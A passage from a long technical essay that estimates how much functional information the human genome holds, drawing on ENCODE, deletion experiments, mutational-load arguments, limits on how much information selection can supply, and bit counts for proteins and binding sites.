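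Plant DNA in human cells is another possible control. In one human cell line, pieces of chromosomes from the small plant *Arabidopsis* joined human chromosome 15. *Molecular organization of recombinant human-Arabidopsis chromosomes in hybrid cell lines* describes the pieces as randomly intermingled, and most of the plant DNA disappeared as the cells grew. According to *Epigenetic Distribution of Recombinant Plant Chromosome Fragments*, about 30 million bases remained after 300 days, roughly 300 times as much DNA as in the reversed locus. The human cells had attached methyl groups, a common chemical mark on DNA, to the plant DNA in a pattern similar to that of their own chromosomes. Cells evidently mark DNA that has never had a function in any animal. Plant DNA isn't random, though, since it contains genes and promoters that evolved in another organism and might partly work in a human cell.

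### Deleting DNA on a large scale

Deleting DNA is a more direct test of whether an organism needs it. In *Megabase deletions of gene deserts result in viable mice* (2004), Nobrega and colleagues removed two gene-free regions from mice, one 1.5 million bases long and the other 0.8 million. Mice missing both copies of a region survived and bred, and the researchers found no clear difference between them and normal mice.

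The mice's survival was surprising because the deleted regions contained more than 1,200 noncoding sequences conserved between humans and rodents. A later experiment removed "ultraconserved" elements, which are identical in humans, mice and rats, and again produced viable mice. Either conservation is a poor sign of function or the tests missed some effects of the deletions. Dickel and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation in *Ultraconserved Enhancers Are Required for Normal Development* (2018). Mice that lacked certain ultraconserved enhancers were also viable and fertile, but closer examination showed that most had abnormal brains or grew poorly.

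Two papers from 2025 extended deletion experiments to whole mammalian genomes in cell culture. In *Randomizing the human genome by engineering recombination between repeat elements*, Koeppel and colleagues inserted up to 1,697 copies of a short recombination site into the transposable elements of human cells. An enzyme then joined pairs of sites at random, which deleted, inverted or moved the DNA between them. Each cell acquired more than 100 large rearrangements. As the cells grew, those with shorter rearrangements that avoided essential genes did best. In 29 lines studied closely, deletions changed the activity of the genes they removed but not of genes nearby. Pinglay and colleagues reported a similar method, Genome-Shuffle-seq, which produces and maps thousands of rearrangements in one experiment.

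Human cells can evidently lose long stretches of noncoding DNA and keep dividing. Growth in a dish is a weak test of function, however, because a cell can lose enhancers that help the body build a brain, fight an infection or survive a famine and still grow normally. Many laboratory cell lines also have two or more copies of each chromosome, so the remaining copies can make up for a deletion in one.

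Small effects are also hard to detect in cell culture. If a deletion slows growth by 0.1% per generation, cells with the deletion would be only 3% rarer relative to the others after 30 generations. Over thousands of human generations, however, selection can quite reliably remove a mutation with that effect. Di and colleagues found that about four-fifths of harmful noncoding mutations have effects smaller than this, so most of the functional bases they inferred would look dispensable in such an experiment.

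Tests that add DNA to cells have the opposite weakness, because they can detect regulatory activity that a sequence may never show in its natural place. *High-resolution genome-wide functional dissection of transcriptional regulatory regions* describes an experiment that placed short pieces of human DNA in small circles of DNA and measured whether they increased transcription. Of the pieces that did, 52% came from regions that the same type of cell normally keeps inactive.

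### Where the two sides stand

Kellis and colleagues did not defend 80% as an estimate of how much DNA the organism needs. They wrote that biochemical signatures alone can't prove function and that a vast part of the genome shows reproducible activity but appears to evolve neutrally. They recommended combining evidence from biochemical activity, evolutionary constraint, and the effects of altering the DNA. They also said the project's maps mattered far more than any interim estimate of the functional share. Sandwalk (2014), a blog critical of ENCODE, described this as a retreat by people pretending they had never meant the original claim.

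Combining different kinds of evidence doesn't necessarily produce agreement. *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* used 22 biochemical and conservation measures to estimate the probability that each base is functional, and 33.3% of the genome had a probability above one-half. The method assumes that the 22 measures are independent of one another among functional bases, and likewise among nonfunctional ones. But several chromatin signals tend to occur together for reasons unrelated to whether a base is functional, so the method probably counts some evidence more than once.

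ENCODE has since narrowed its language. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* (2020) restricts functional elements to those that specify a product or have "mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation". ENCODE's registry then listed 926,535 candidate regulatory elements in humans, covering 7.9% of the genome. *Perspectives on ENCODE*, from the same year, says only that these elements "may serve functional roles". The registry has grown to about 2.35 million candidate elements in humans as the project has tested more cell types.

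The critics' position has changed less. *Genomic indicators of gene function*, a more recent review of the evidence, treats junk as the null hypothesis, so researchers must demonstrate function before claiming it. In 2026 the two sides still define "function" differently, but they disagree less about the facts than they did in 2012. Both accept that activity extends far beyond the constrained part of the genome and that at least some of this activity has no effect on fitness. It is still unclear how much of the unconstrained activity matters in ways that current tests can't detect.

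### What each definition implies for a count of bits

If function means a selected effect, the estimates of 200 to 330 million constrained bases give at most 50 to 83 MB at two bits per base. The same rate gives 623 MB for ENCODE's 80.4%, but it is far too high for most of that DNA, because a large fraction of all possible sequences would show the same kind of activity.

A region of 1,000 bases can store 2,000 bits, but it may count as functional because a protein binds to one 6-base motif somewhere inside it. If the motif can lie anywhere on either strand, about 38% of random sequences of that length contain it, so the region's functional information is only −log₂ 0.38, or about 1.4 bits. If the motif has to be at one exact position, the functional information is 12 bits.

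Transcription in yeast needs even less information. More than 99% of the bases in foreign DNA end up in RNA, so being transcribed requires about a hundredth of a bit. The reversed locus suggests that mammalian cells are more selective, so transcription in them probably needs more information. Once it starts, though, the cell can copy thousands of bases whose identity makes no difference. The genome's functional information could therefore be far below 623 MB, even if all the activity ENCODE detected were useful in some way.

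## How much functional DNA mutation allows a species to keep

Mutation provides a way to check these estimates without biochemical assays or the genomes of other species. Every child has mutations that neither parent carried. The more of the genome is functional, the more of these mutations are harmful, and selection can remove harmful mutations only if some people die young or have fewer children. Geneticists have long argued that humans don't have enough children to maintain a genome that is mostly functional. In its simplest form, this argument is too strong, because it also rules out the 8% to 10% that measurements of constraint support.

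### From new mutations to children per couple

*Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference* (2025) reports 98 to 206 new mutations per child in a family of 28 people whose genomes were sequenced almost completely. About 75 of these were changes to single bases. Most of the others were insertions, deletions or larger changes in tandem repeats, which mutate unusually fast. Counting only the 75 makes it easier to argue that much of the genome is functional.

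If M is the number of new mutations per child, f the functional fraction of the genome, and p the share of mutations in functional DNA that do harm, then the number of new harmful mutations per child is

U = M × f × p.

With 8% of the genome functional, six of the 75 mutations fall in functional DNA. If 40% of those are harmful, U is 2.4.

The cost to the population doesn't depend on how harmful each mutation is. A mutation that lowers its carriers' reproduction by 10% lasts about ten generations on average, and one that lowers it by 1% lasts about 100. Either way, the losses add up to about one death or one failure to reproduce. When new mutations balance those that selection removes, a single position in the genome lowers average fitness by a factor of 1 − 2u, where u is the rate of harmful mutation per copy and the 2 is there because everyone has two copies. If n such positions act independently,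 the factors multiply:

average fitness = (1 − 2u)ⁿ ≈ e⁻²ⁿᵘ = e⁻ᵁ,

measured against a person with no harmful mutations at all. (If the mutations do harm only in people with two copies, the exponent is half as large.) Two children per couple must survive and reproduce to keep the population constant, so each couple needs about 2eᵁ children. *Mutation load under additive fitness effects* works through an estimate of U = 2.2 for humans. Average fitness is then 0.11, so 89% of children die without reproducing, and each woman needs about 18.

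The table gives the number of children per couple for three functional fractions and three harmful shares, with M set to 75. The shares come from protein-coding DNA, where about 4% of mutations cut a protein short and 76% change the protein in some way. The middle share is 40%, assuming about half of all amino-acid replacements are harmful.

| Functional fraction | 4% harmful | 40% harmful | 76% harmful |
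|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.5 (U = 0.24) | 22 (U = 2.4) | 190 (U = 4.6) |
| 25% | 4.2 (U = 0.75) | 3,600 (U = 7.5) | 3.1 million (U = 14) |
| 80% | 22 (U = 2.4) | 53 billion (U = 24) | 1.3 × 10²⁰ (U = 46) |

Because U is in the exponent, fairly small disagreements about p change the answer from a large family to an impossible one.

### From Muller to Graur

The idea of mutational load goes back to J. B. S. Haldane in the 1930s, but Sandwalk (2017) traces the modern argument to a 1950 paper by the geneticist Hermann Muller. Nobody could sequence DNA then, so the early calculations counted genes instead of bases. In a 1969 passage quoted by Sandwalk (2013), Jack King and Thomas Jukes estimated that each gene acquires a lethal or disabling mutation at a rate between one in a million and one in 100,000 per generation. With 40,000 genes, 4% to 40% of eggs and sperm would carry a new mutation of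 this kind. King and Jukes concluded that there couldn't be many more genes than that.

Ohno set a looser limit of around 100,000 genes in 1972, as Gallagher recounts in *Junk Worth Keeping*. At the higher of King and Jukes's two rates, a genome with 100,000 genes would give each child two new harmful mutations, and each couple would need 15 children. At the lower rate, 2.4 children would be enough. Ohno still concluded from the calculations that at least 90% of the genome is junk.

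Graur (2017), in *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, redid the calculation with bases. Replacement fertility, the number of children needed to keep a population constant, has historically ranged from about 2.1 to 3.5 per couple. Graur originally set the highest tolerable value at 3.6 and found that no more than 25% of the genome could be functional. Kever's university announcement, *New Limits to Functional Portion of Human Genome Reported*, gave 10% to 15% as the probable range.

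Two years later, a *Corrigendum* (2019) added a factor of 2 that was missing from the formula for average fitness. The corrected paper lowers the limit to 15%, assuming four children per couple. If 80% of the genome were functional, each couple would need at least 102 children.

The correction probably made the calculation worse. The factor of 2 belongs in the formula when n is the number of positions, because each position has two copies. Graur's n is already the number of bases in both copies, 6.1 billion, so the corrected formula counts every base twice. Benjamin Galeota-Sprung and Paul Sniegowski, who had spotted the missing factor, made this objection in 2020 with Warren Ewens in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*. Counting each base once lowers the number of children each couple would need from 102 to about 14. It also puts the limit back at 24% to 28%,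 depending on whether couples can have 3.6 children or four.

A bigger problem is the harmful share, the fraction of mutations in functional DNA that do harm. Both versions of Graur's limit use the lowest mutation rate and the lowest harmful share, 4%, which is meant to be generous. But if 25% of the genome is functional, a 4% share means that only 1% of all new mutations do harm. Graur acknowledges that a share above 20% would push the limit below 2%, calls that result "clearly false", and infers that the true share must be very small.

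Direct estimates don't support that inference. Di and colleagues found that about 76% of mutations that change an amino acid are harmful, as are about 55% of mutations at the most conserved candidate noncoding sites and 30% of mutations in promoters. Only enhancers, at about 9%, come near 4%. Counting enhancers as wholly or only partly functional DNA changes f and p a lot, but not their product, which determines U.

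Other versions of the argument choose the tolerable load directly. *The Case for Junk DNA* starts from the traditional rule that a species can bear about one new harmful mutation per person per generation, which corresponds to 5.4 children per couple. Each person has 70 to 150 new mutations in total, so under this rule the exact sequence of only about 1% of the genome can be essential. The paper then raises the maximum to 10%, because it cites estimates that people survive with 2.1 to 10 harmful mutations each.

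### The measured amount already breaks the limit

If 10% of the genome is functional and 76% of mutations there do harm, U is 5.7 and each couple needs about 600 children. Even if 76% is too high for most functional DNA, Di and colleagues' corrected estimate for noncoding DNA gives a similar result. Their figure, 7.7% of mutations, is already the product of f and p. With 75 new mutations per child, U is about 5.8 before counting any damage to proteins, and each couple needs about 650 children.

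Some of those mutations have effects so slight that selection hardly acts on them, so 5.8 may overstate the relevant number. *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* (Matheson, Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes a deliberately conservative estimate that leaves out the 45% of the genome dominated by dead transposable elements. The other 55% evolves 5.7% more slowly than that 45%, so selection must have removed about 5.7% of the mutations in it. At 1.1 mutations per hundred million bases, that comes to 2.1 harmful mutations per person, which would still require 16 children per couple.

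Human couples have never needed to average 16 children, let alone 650. The evidence for constraint comes from several independent methods, and all of them would have to be wrong by a large factor for the formula to be right. Much more probably, the formula overestimates how much harmful mutations reduce fitness.

### Selection compares people with one another

The formula compares everyone with a person who has no harmful mutations, and no such person has ever lived. The evolutionary biologists Theodosius Dobzhansky, Sewall Wright and Ernst Mayr raised this objection to load calculations between the 1950s and the 1970s. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues redid the calculation using the fittest person likely to exist as the standard.

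If one copy of a harmful mutation lowers fitness by a fraction c, a person carries U/c harmful mutations on average. In one of their examples, 5% of the genome is functional, U is 1.6 and c is 0.5%, so the average is 320, with a standard deviation of about 18. The chance of a person carrying none is e⁻³²⁰, or about one in 10¹³⁹.

The logarithm of fitness has a standard deviation of √(Uc), so the fittest person's advantage over the average is about

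e^(z√(Uc)),

where z is how many standard deviations above the average the fittest person lies. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues take z as 5 for a population of a billion. Their fittest person carries about 230 harmful mutations and has 1.56 times the average fitness, whereas the imaginary mutation-free person has 4.95 times. (The best of a billion should lie nearer six standard deviations out, which raises 1.56 to 1.71 and changes nothing important.) In a constant population, someone with 1.56 times the average number of children has about three.

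This works because selection can act through competition. In most species, many of the young die of hunger or disease, or never find a mate, whatever their genes. If harmful mutations mainly influence which individuals die or go without a mate, they needn't increase the total number by much. The original formula treats each mutation as causing additional deaths, as if food and territory were unlimited and survival depended on a fixed standard. Some mutations do cause additional deaths, such as those that stop an embryo from developing, but they are a small minority.

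This formula, unlike the older one, depends on how harmful the mutations are. Matheson and colleagues argue that Galeota-Sprung's team assumed effects that were too mild. They use an average c of 0.9%, inferred from European genomes. The next table compares the two approaches for a population of 10,000, where z is about 3.85, assuming that 40% of mutations in functional DNA are harmful. The last column uses a much milder effect, in the range of most harmful noncoding mutations.

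| Functional fraction | U | Children per couple by the load formula | Fittest person relative to average, c = 0.9% | Fittest person relative to average, c = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.4 | 22 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 3,600 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 24 | 53 billion | 6.0 | 1.5 |

If 8% of the genome is functional, the fittest person needs to have three or four children, which isn't a problem. If 80% is functional and mutations have the stronger effects, that person needs about 12, which is high but physically possible. With milder effects, 80% isn't a problem either. Mutational load therefore can't rule out 80% by itself, because it limits the combination of how much DNA is functional and how strongly each mutation affects fitness.

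Matheson and colleagues also simulated a population of 20,000 in which each child had two to ten new harmful mutations. Many of the mildest ones spread to everybody by chance, which would have steadily reduced fitness if rarer beneficial mutations had not made up for the loss. In one run of 200,000 generations, 56,255 harmful mutations and 6,387 beneficial ones spread to everybody, but the beneficial ones had effects about 100 times as large on average. Compensating for the damage slowed adaptation to new conditions by 13% with two new harmful mutations per child and by 55% with ten. High rates of harmful mutation also caused fitness differences between individuals, typically 15% to 40% between any two.

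### Whether harmful mutations compound

Another reply questions the assumption that mutations act independently. If each additional mutation does more harm than the last (synergistic epistasis), people with unusually many mutations are much less likely to reproduce. Each failure to reproduce then removes more mutations than average, so the population needs fewer failures to keep harmful mutations from accumulating.

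Sohail, Vakhrusheva and colleagues, in *Negative selection in humans and fruit flies involves synergistic epistasis*, looked for signs of this in the number of rare damaging mutations that people carry. If the mutations act independently, the variance of that number should equal the sum of the variances at each position. If selection removes people with the most mutations, the variance should be smaller. Harvard Medical School's *Natural Selection Against Disease-Causing Mutations in Humans is Ongoing* describes the result as a significant shortage of people with many highly damaging mutations, in samples from Europe, Asia and Africa.

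Graur was unconvinced. In Dutch genomes, the ratio of observed to expected variance was 0.93 for mutations likely to disable a gene, but these were only about 3% of the mutations studied. The ratio was 2.08 for mutations that change an amino acid, which made up about 65% of the total. Taken at face value, this suggests that harmful mutations usually interact in the opposite way, which would increase the load.

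A ratio above 1 can also arise without any interaction, because people whose ancestors came from the same area tend to share variants. So the 2.08 is weak evidence against compounding, and the 0.93 is modest evidence for it. Graur also cites a search through 24 million pairs of positions in about 16,000 African Americans, which found one suspected interaction. But a test of individual pairs would miss an effect from thousands of tiny interactions. Compounding may well help humans tolerate a high U, but the argument from relative fitness doesn't depend on it.

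### Counting the bits that selection can supply

A separate argument concerns how fast selection can add information to the genome. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined the genetic information in an adaptation as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. A new variant that starts at frequency q has probability q of spreading to the whole population by chance alone. Selection that makes this outcome nearly certain therefore adds −log₂ q bits. For a variant that starts as one copy in a population of 10,000, which has 20,000 copies of each gene, this is about 14 bits.

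Spreading a variant has a cost, because those without it must leave fewer descendants than those with it. Kimura called the resulting loss of average fitness the substitutional load. In the simplest case, the loss adds up to −ln q over the whole replacement, so dividing load by ln 2 gives bits:

bits per generation = substitutional load / ln 2.

Kimura used Haldane's rate of one substitution every 300 generations and estimated the load at 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. At one generation a year, a lineage would accumulate about 145 million bits, or 18 MB, over the 500 million years since the Cambrian began. That is close to the top of Kimura's range for the information needed to specify human anatomy, which is a hundred million bits.

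This estimate covers the information selection has added through successful new variants at an assumed rate. It is not a limit on what a genome can hold. R. P. Worden tried to derive a limit in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995). If parents have 16 children and two survive, selection has picked one in eight, which is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Worden argued that a whole species can gain no more information per generation than this kind of selection pressure allows, and that it usually gains a small fraction of a bit.

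Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, combined this with the load argument in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). Mammals lose roughly half of each generation to selection, which provides about one bit of information per generation. Copying makes about one error per hundred million bases. If removing each harmful mutation takes one bit of selection, selection can maintain only about a hundred million bases. At two bits per base, the meaningful part of the human genome must fit in 25 MB.

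A hundred million bases is about 3.2% of the genome, well below the 200 to 330 million that appear to be under constraint. Yudkowsky also warns in his post that the calculation failed a test. He wrote a simulation in which each couple had four children and the better half of the population bred, and it maintained more information than the bound allowed. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, rewrote the program and found that the maximum scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. If so, the entire genome could be meaningful. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25 MB figure but kept the broader view that evolution has limits of some kind.

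In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection, much like the one that Peck and Waxman's model illustrates. He argued that because bases interact, far more of them can matter than were ever selected for. Yudkowsky replied that every base that matters is still subject to copying errors, whatever its origin, so selection must maintain all of them. This reply is sound, but it makes the bound depend entirely on how much selection is needed to maintain those bases, which is where the simulation had revealed the error.

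### Why recombination changes the answer

In the simple model, each harmful mutation leads to one death on average, but a single death can remove many mutations. Sexual reproduction makes this routine. Recombination shuffles the two copies of each chromosome before parents pass on their DNA, so some children inherit few of the family's harmful mutations and others inherit many. When a child with many fails to reproduce, all the copies it carried are removed from the population together.

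A summary of the discussion on LessWrong explains the inverse square with a short calculation. If people carry H harmful mutations on average and mating is random, the number varies with a standard deviation of about √H. Allowing only the better half to breed lowers the average by about 0.8√H. At equilibrium this equals the number of new harmful mutations:

U = 0.8√H, so H ≈ 1.6U².

If every base in the genome matters and all 75 new mutations are harmful, the population settles at about 8,800 harmful mutations per person, or one in every 700,000 of the 6.2 billion bases in both copies of the genome. Each couple then needs four children. The load formula gives 2e⁷⁵, or about 7 × 10³², children per couple.

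Real selection is much less efficient than this. To match the example, it would have to rank people exactly by their number of mutations, but who survives and reproduces depends a lot on luck. The example shows only that no general law ties one bit of selection to one mutation.

In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, Watkins used a thought experiment to find how much information selection can maintain. Alice, a geneticist in prison, can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. She releases the last generation, and Bob catches one fly and reads its genome. The most information Bob can recover about Alice's breeding choices is the most that selective breeding can store in one genome.

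For a short genome with u errors per position, breeding from half the population can keep every position correct as long as at least half the offspring have no new errors. This requires the genome to be shorter than about 0.69/u positions. At one error per hundred million bases, the maximum is 69 million bases, or 17 MB at two bits each. The chemist Manfred Eigen and colleagues had found a similar limit for the earliest living things. For organisms that reproduce by cloning, the limit rises only slowly with longer genomes and larger populations. Yudkowsky's 25 MB is therefore roughly right for a species without recombination.

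With recombination and a very long genome, the maximum in Watkins's model is about 0.11/u² bits, or more than 100 terabytes at the same error rate. Reaching it requires selection to influence each position only slightly. If selection makes the preferred state 55% likely instead of 50%, one position holds about 0.007 bits, so a billion positions hold about 900 kilobytes. The maximum also requires a population of at least 25 million. For a population of 10,000, which is close to the effective size of the human population over its history, Watkins's formulas give about 57 gigabytes, more than 70 times the storage capacity of the human genome.

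In 1999, the physicist David MacKay found a similar contrast in the rate of gain. In his model, a population without recombination gains up to about one bit per generation, and one with recombination can gain on the order of √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome. For 200 million functional bases, √G is about 14,000. Worden replied in 2022 that the model assumes every gene adds independently to fitness, which is true of no real organism, and that the original speed limit still holds.

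Worden's limit still fails as a general rule, even though MacKay's and Watkins's models idealise selection and real species surely gain information far more slowly than either allows. Michal Hledík, Nick Barton and Gašper Tkačik published a more general result in 2022. They measure information by how far selection pushes a population away from the states it would reach by chance. The rate of gain can't exceed the population size multiplied by the cost of selection, which they measure by the variation in fitness or by the load. Hledík (2024) reprints this result in *Genetic information and biological optimization*, along with an example in which random changes in gene frequency break Worden's bound.

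This bound holds for any pattern of selection, mutation and recombination. For a population of 10,000 people with the fitness differences that Matheson and colleagues infer, it allows hundreds of bits or more per generation. As in Watkins's model, information is easiest to maintain when it is spread over many positions, each under weak selection.

### The limit set by weak selection

Mutation therefore sets no useful limit on how much functional DNA a species like ours can keep, although it does limit species that reproduce by cloning. Mutation load also doesn't apply to DNA that serves only as a spacer. Chance sets a stronger limit, because it overwhelms selection on mutations with very weak effects.

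This matters for anyone who uses weak selection to reconcile 80% functional DNA with a tolerable load. If one copy of a harmful mutation lowers fitness by a fraction c in a population of effective size N, then the position changes over evolutionary time at

S / (eˢ − 1), with S = 4Nc,

times the neutral rate. The mildest effect that Galeota-Sprung and colleagues considered was 0.005% per copy. With that effect and N at 10,000, S is 2, and even a fully functional genome would be easy to bear. But functional positions would change at only 31% of the neutral rate, and comparisons between species would reveal constraint almost everywhere.

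If the effects were ten times smaller, positions would change at 90% of the neutral rate, so most of the constraint would be hidden. But selection would also have almost no control over the sequence. A position with one preferred base would have that base only 29% of the time, versus 25% by chance, and would hold about 0.006 bits. If 80% of the genome were functional in this sense, it would hold about 1.8 MB of information in total.

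## Converting functional bases into bits

Weak selection is one reason why a functional base can hold less than 2 bits. Another is that several bases may work equally well at the same position. If j of the four bases are acceptable, the position holds

log₂(4/j) bits,

which is 2 bits for one acceptable base, 1 bit for two and 0.42 bits for three. Counting two bits for every constrained base assumes that only one letter would do at each of them, which is often false.

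Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, define genetic information in a way that covers both cases:

information = Σ p log₂(p/q) bits,

where p is the probability of a genome when selection acts, q is its probability under mutation and chance alone, and the sum runs over all possible genomes. For a single position with one preferred base, in a population of 10,000, the formula gives almost 2 bits if any change lowers fitness by 0.1% per copy. The amount falls to 1.6 bits for an effect of 0.01%, 0.7 bits for 0.005% and 0.02 bits for 0.001%. About four-fifths of harmful noncoding mutations have effects below 0.1%, so many functional bases probably hold less than the full amount for this reason alone.

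Di and colleagues' count of noncoding bases already makes some allowance for tolerated changes, because it counts a base as a third of a base when only one of the three possible changes is harmful. At two bits per counted base, such a position contributes 0.67 bits instead of the correct 0.42. Their corrected range of 180 to 240 million bases comes to 45 to 60 MB at two bits per base, but only 28 to 37 MB if all the harmful mutations fall at positions where only one change is harmful.

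Hledík and colleagues expect regions under detectable selection to hold less than two bits per base. They also argue that the rest of the genome could hold considerable information in total, spread over many weakly selected positions. But at 0.006 bits per base, it would add only about 2 MB.

### Protein-coding sequence

A codon can store 6 bits, but the protein depends only on which of 20 amino acids the codon specifies, or whether it means "stop". If these 21 outcomes are equally likely, a codon holds log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits, or 1.46 bits per base.

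This still assumes that the protein needs one exact amino acid at every site. The 20 amino acids share 61 codons, about three each, so if a site accepts k different amino acids, roughly 3k of the 64 codons will work there, and

bits per codon ≈ log₂(21/k).

*On the entropy of protein families* (Barton, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2015) provides one estimate of k. They used PFAM, a database that groups related proteins from many organisms into families, and calculated how much the amino acids vary at each site in 16,229 families. The average entropy was 2.49 in natural-logarithm units, or 3.6 bits, equivalent to a free choice among 12 amino acids. A codon would then hold only 0.8 bits.

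That is almost certainly too low for a human protein. A family contains proteins from very different organisms, and an amino acid that works in one may fail in another. The calculation also treats every site as independent, although some amino acids work only in combination with others elsewhere in the protein. *Inverse Statistical Physics of Protein Sequences* (2017), a review of models that include such interactions, gives about 3.3 amino acids per site, which leaves 2.7 bits per codon.

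Human data suggest a value in between. Di and colleagues found that about 76% of mutations that change an amino acid are harmful. If the same were true of all 19 possible replacements at a site, an average of 5.6 amino acids would be acceptable, counting the original, and a codon would hold 1.9 bits. The real number of bits is probably higher, because single-base mutations tend to swap an amino acid for a chemically similar one, which is more likely to be harmless than a replacement chosen at random.

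The table applies these rates to the 1.2% of the genome in protein-coding exons, about 37 million bases.

| Assumption | Amino acids accepted per site | Bits per codon | Bits per base | Total (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact DNA sequence needed | 1, with one codon | 6 | 2 | 9.3 |
| Exact protein needed | 1 | 4.4 | 1.46 | 6.8 |
| Protein families, with interactions | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0.89 | 4.1 |
| Share of harmful mutations in people | 5.6 | 1.9 | 0.64 | 3.0 |
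| Protein families, independent sites | 12 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 1.3 |

Something like 3 or 4 MB seems the best guess for the information in human proteins.

### Binding sites

Regulatory DNA works largely through binding motifs. The standard way to measure the information in a motif comes from Schneider, Stormo and colleagues (1986), in *Information Content of Binding Sites on Nucleotide Sequences*. They lined up the known binding sites of one protein, counted how often each base occurred at each position, and added up the results:

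information in a motif = Σ (2 − H) bits,

where H is the entropy at one position and the sum runs along the motif. For example, the bacterial enzyme HincII cuts DNA at the sequence GT, then C or T, then A or G, then AC. Four of the positions are fixed and two allow a choice between two bases, so the motif holds 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10 bits. A random sequence should contain one about every 1,000 bases. Small samples make a motif look more informative than it is. With only six known sites, even positions outside the motif appear to hold 0.44 bits each, so Schneider and colleagues subtract a correction.

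They also checked their results independently by calculating how much information it takes to locate the sites. Finding each of y real sites among G possible positions in a genome takes log₂(G/y) bits. *E. coli* has roughly 2,574 places where ribosomes start to build a protein, among 3.9 million possible positions, so finding each one takes 10.6 bits. The sequences at those places contain 11.0 bits per site. Most of the other sites they studied also contained about as much information as it takes to locate them.

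Human binding motifs don't contain enough information to specify a unique place in the genome. Wunderlich and Mirny (2009), in *Different gene regulation strategies revealed by analysis of binding motifs*, applied the same kind of measure to 969 motifs. Bacterial motifs averaged 23 bits, just above the 22 bits needed to specify a unique place in the *E. coli* genome. Motifs from multicellular animals and plants averaged only 12.1 bits, but specifying a unique place in the human genome takes about 31. A 12.1-bit motif should therefore occur by chance about once every 4,000 bases.

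A typical motif of 10 bases contains 12.1 bits, or about 1.2 bits per base. *The evolution of complex gene regulation by low specificity binding sites* (2012) gives a shortcut for calculating a motif's information in bits, n log₂(4/r), where n is the length of the motif and r is the average number of acceptable bases per position. For the typical motif, r is about 1.7.

Even 1.2 bits per base is too much if the motif can move. Wunderlich and Mirny argue that animal cells recognise a regulatory region by a cluster of sites instead of a single one. If a site can lie anywhere within a region of w bases, its contribution is only

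I − log₂ w bits,

where I is the information in the motif. For a 12-bit motif and a region of 500 to 1,000 bases, that leaves 2 to 3 bits per site, or 0.2 to 0.3 bits per base of a 10-base motif. A region would need 10 to 15 sites to reach the 30 or so bits that make it unique. Developmental enhancers in fruit flies have 18 to 25 sites per 1,000 bases, so the explanation is plausible.

Tests for constraint can't detect whether a site could have been arranged differently. Once the site exists, mutations that destroy it are harmful, so its bases stay the same across species. The tests therefore give the same result as if the site had to be exactly where it is, although thousands of other arrangements might have worked.

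The same figures give a rough total for regulatory DNA. ENCODE's 2020 registry of candidate regulatory elements covers 7.9% of the genome, or about 245 million bases. If these elements had 20 sites per 1,000 bases, like the fly enhancers, and each site had to be exactly where it is, they would hold about 7 MB. If the sites could move freely within 1,000 bases, the total would be about 1.3 MB. Real enhancers probably fall between these two cases, because the order and spacing of sites matter in some of them. Human elements may also have fewer sites than fly enhancers, and the calculation leaves out any sequence that matters for other reasons.

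### Copies, overlaps, spacers and combinations

Adding up the totals for genes and motifs doesn't give the total for the genome, partly because some genes are duplicated. Suppose a gene needs 3,000 bits and the genome contains two copies. If the organism needs both, because it needs twice as much of the protein, the functional information is 6,000 bits. A compressed description of the genome would still need only about 3,000, since it can repeat the first copy. If either copy would be enough, twice as many random genomes contain a working gene, so the functional information is 2,999 bits. Parkhomchuk makes a similar point about density in *Information Theory of Genomes*: just after a duplication, the two copies hold the same information as before in twice the space. Counting the copies once makes more sense for a forecaster interested in how much evolution had to specify.

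Some DNA that codes for protein also has a second function. Exons contain short sequences called splicing enhancers, which help the cell cut its RNA copies in the right places. *Exonic splice regulation imposes strong selection at synonymous sites* reports strong purifying selection at about a quarter of the positions in these enhancers where any base would give the same amino acid. If selection allows only one base at each position in that quarter, the average across all such positions is 0.5 bits, which a count based on amino acids would miss. The overlap raises the information per base in coding DNA, but never above 2 bits. Adding the totals for two overlapping functions could exceed that limit by counting the same base twice.

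Spacers hold very little information. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a motif with fixed parts of 12 and 4 bases, separated by a gap that can have any of four lengths. The fixed parts hold 24 and 8 bits, and the variable gap length subtracts log₂ 4 = 2 bits, for a total of 30. The bases inside the gap add nothing. Specifying one length out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, whereas 1,000 bases can store 2,000.

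Combinations of bases are the hardest complication because they can make an estimate too high or too low. Many RNA molecules fold back on themselves, so that a base on one side pairs with a base on the other. If any of the four matching pairs works, 4 of the 16 possible combinations are acceptable, and the two bases together hold 2 bits. A test for constraint would give 4 bits, because changing either base alone does harm. A comparison of distant species in which all four pairs had become equally common would give zero, because neither position would show a preference for any base.

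Interactions of this kind matter in proteins. *Inverse Statistical Physics of Protein Sequences* describes tests on simplified model proteins, chains of 27 units that fold into a small cube. New sequences that matched only the frequency of each amino acid at each site rarely folded correctly, but most of those that also matched the correlations between pairs of sites did.

Regulatory DNA may be simpler. *Genotype to Phenotype Mapping and the Fitness Landscape* (Otwinowski and Nemenman, 2013) analysed many mutated versions of a 75-base bacterial promoter. The separate effects of single bases accounted for about two-thirds of the explainable variation in activity. Interactions between pairs accounted for another 7%, or 15% within the binding sites, and there was no sign of interactions among three bases. If human promoters behave similarly, adding up the contributions of individual positions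 should work reasonably well within a binding site. But a single promoter can't show how strongly genes and enhancers across a whole genome depend on one another.

### What Gulko and Siepel's 1.6 MB measures

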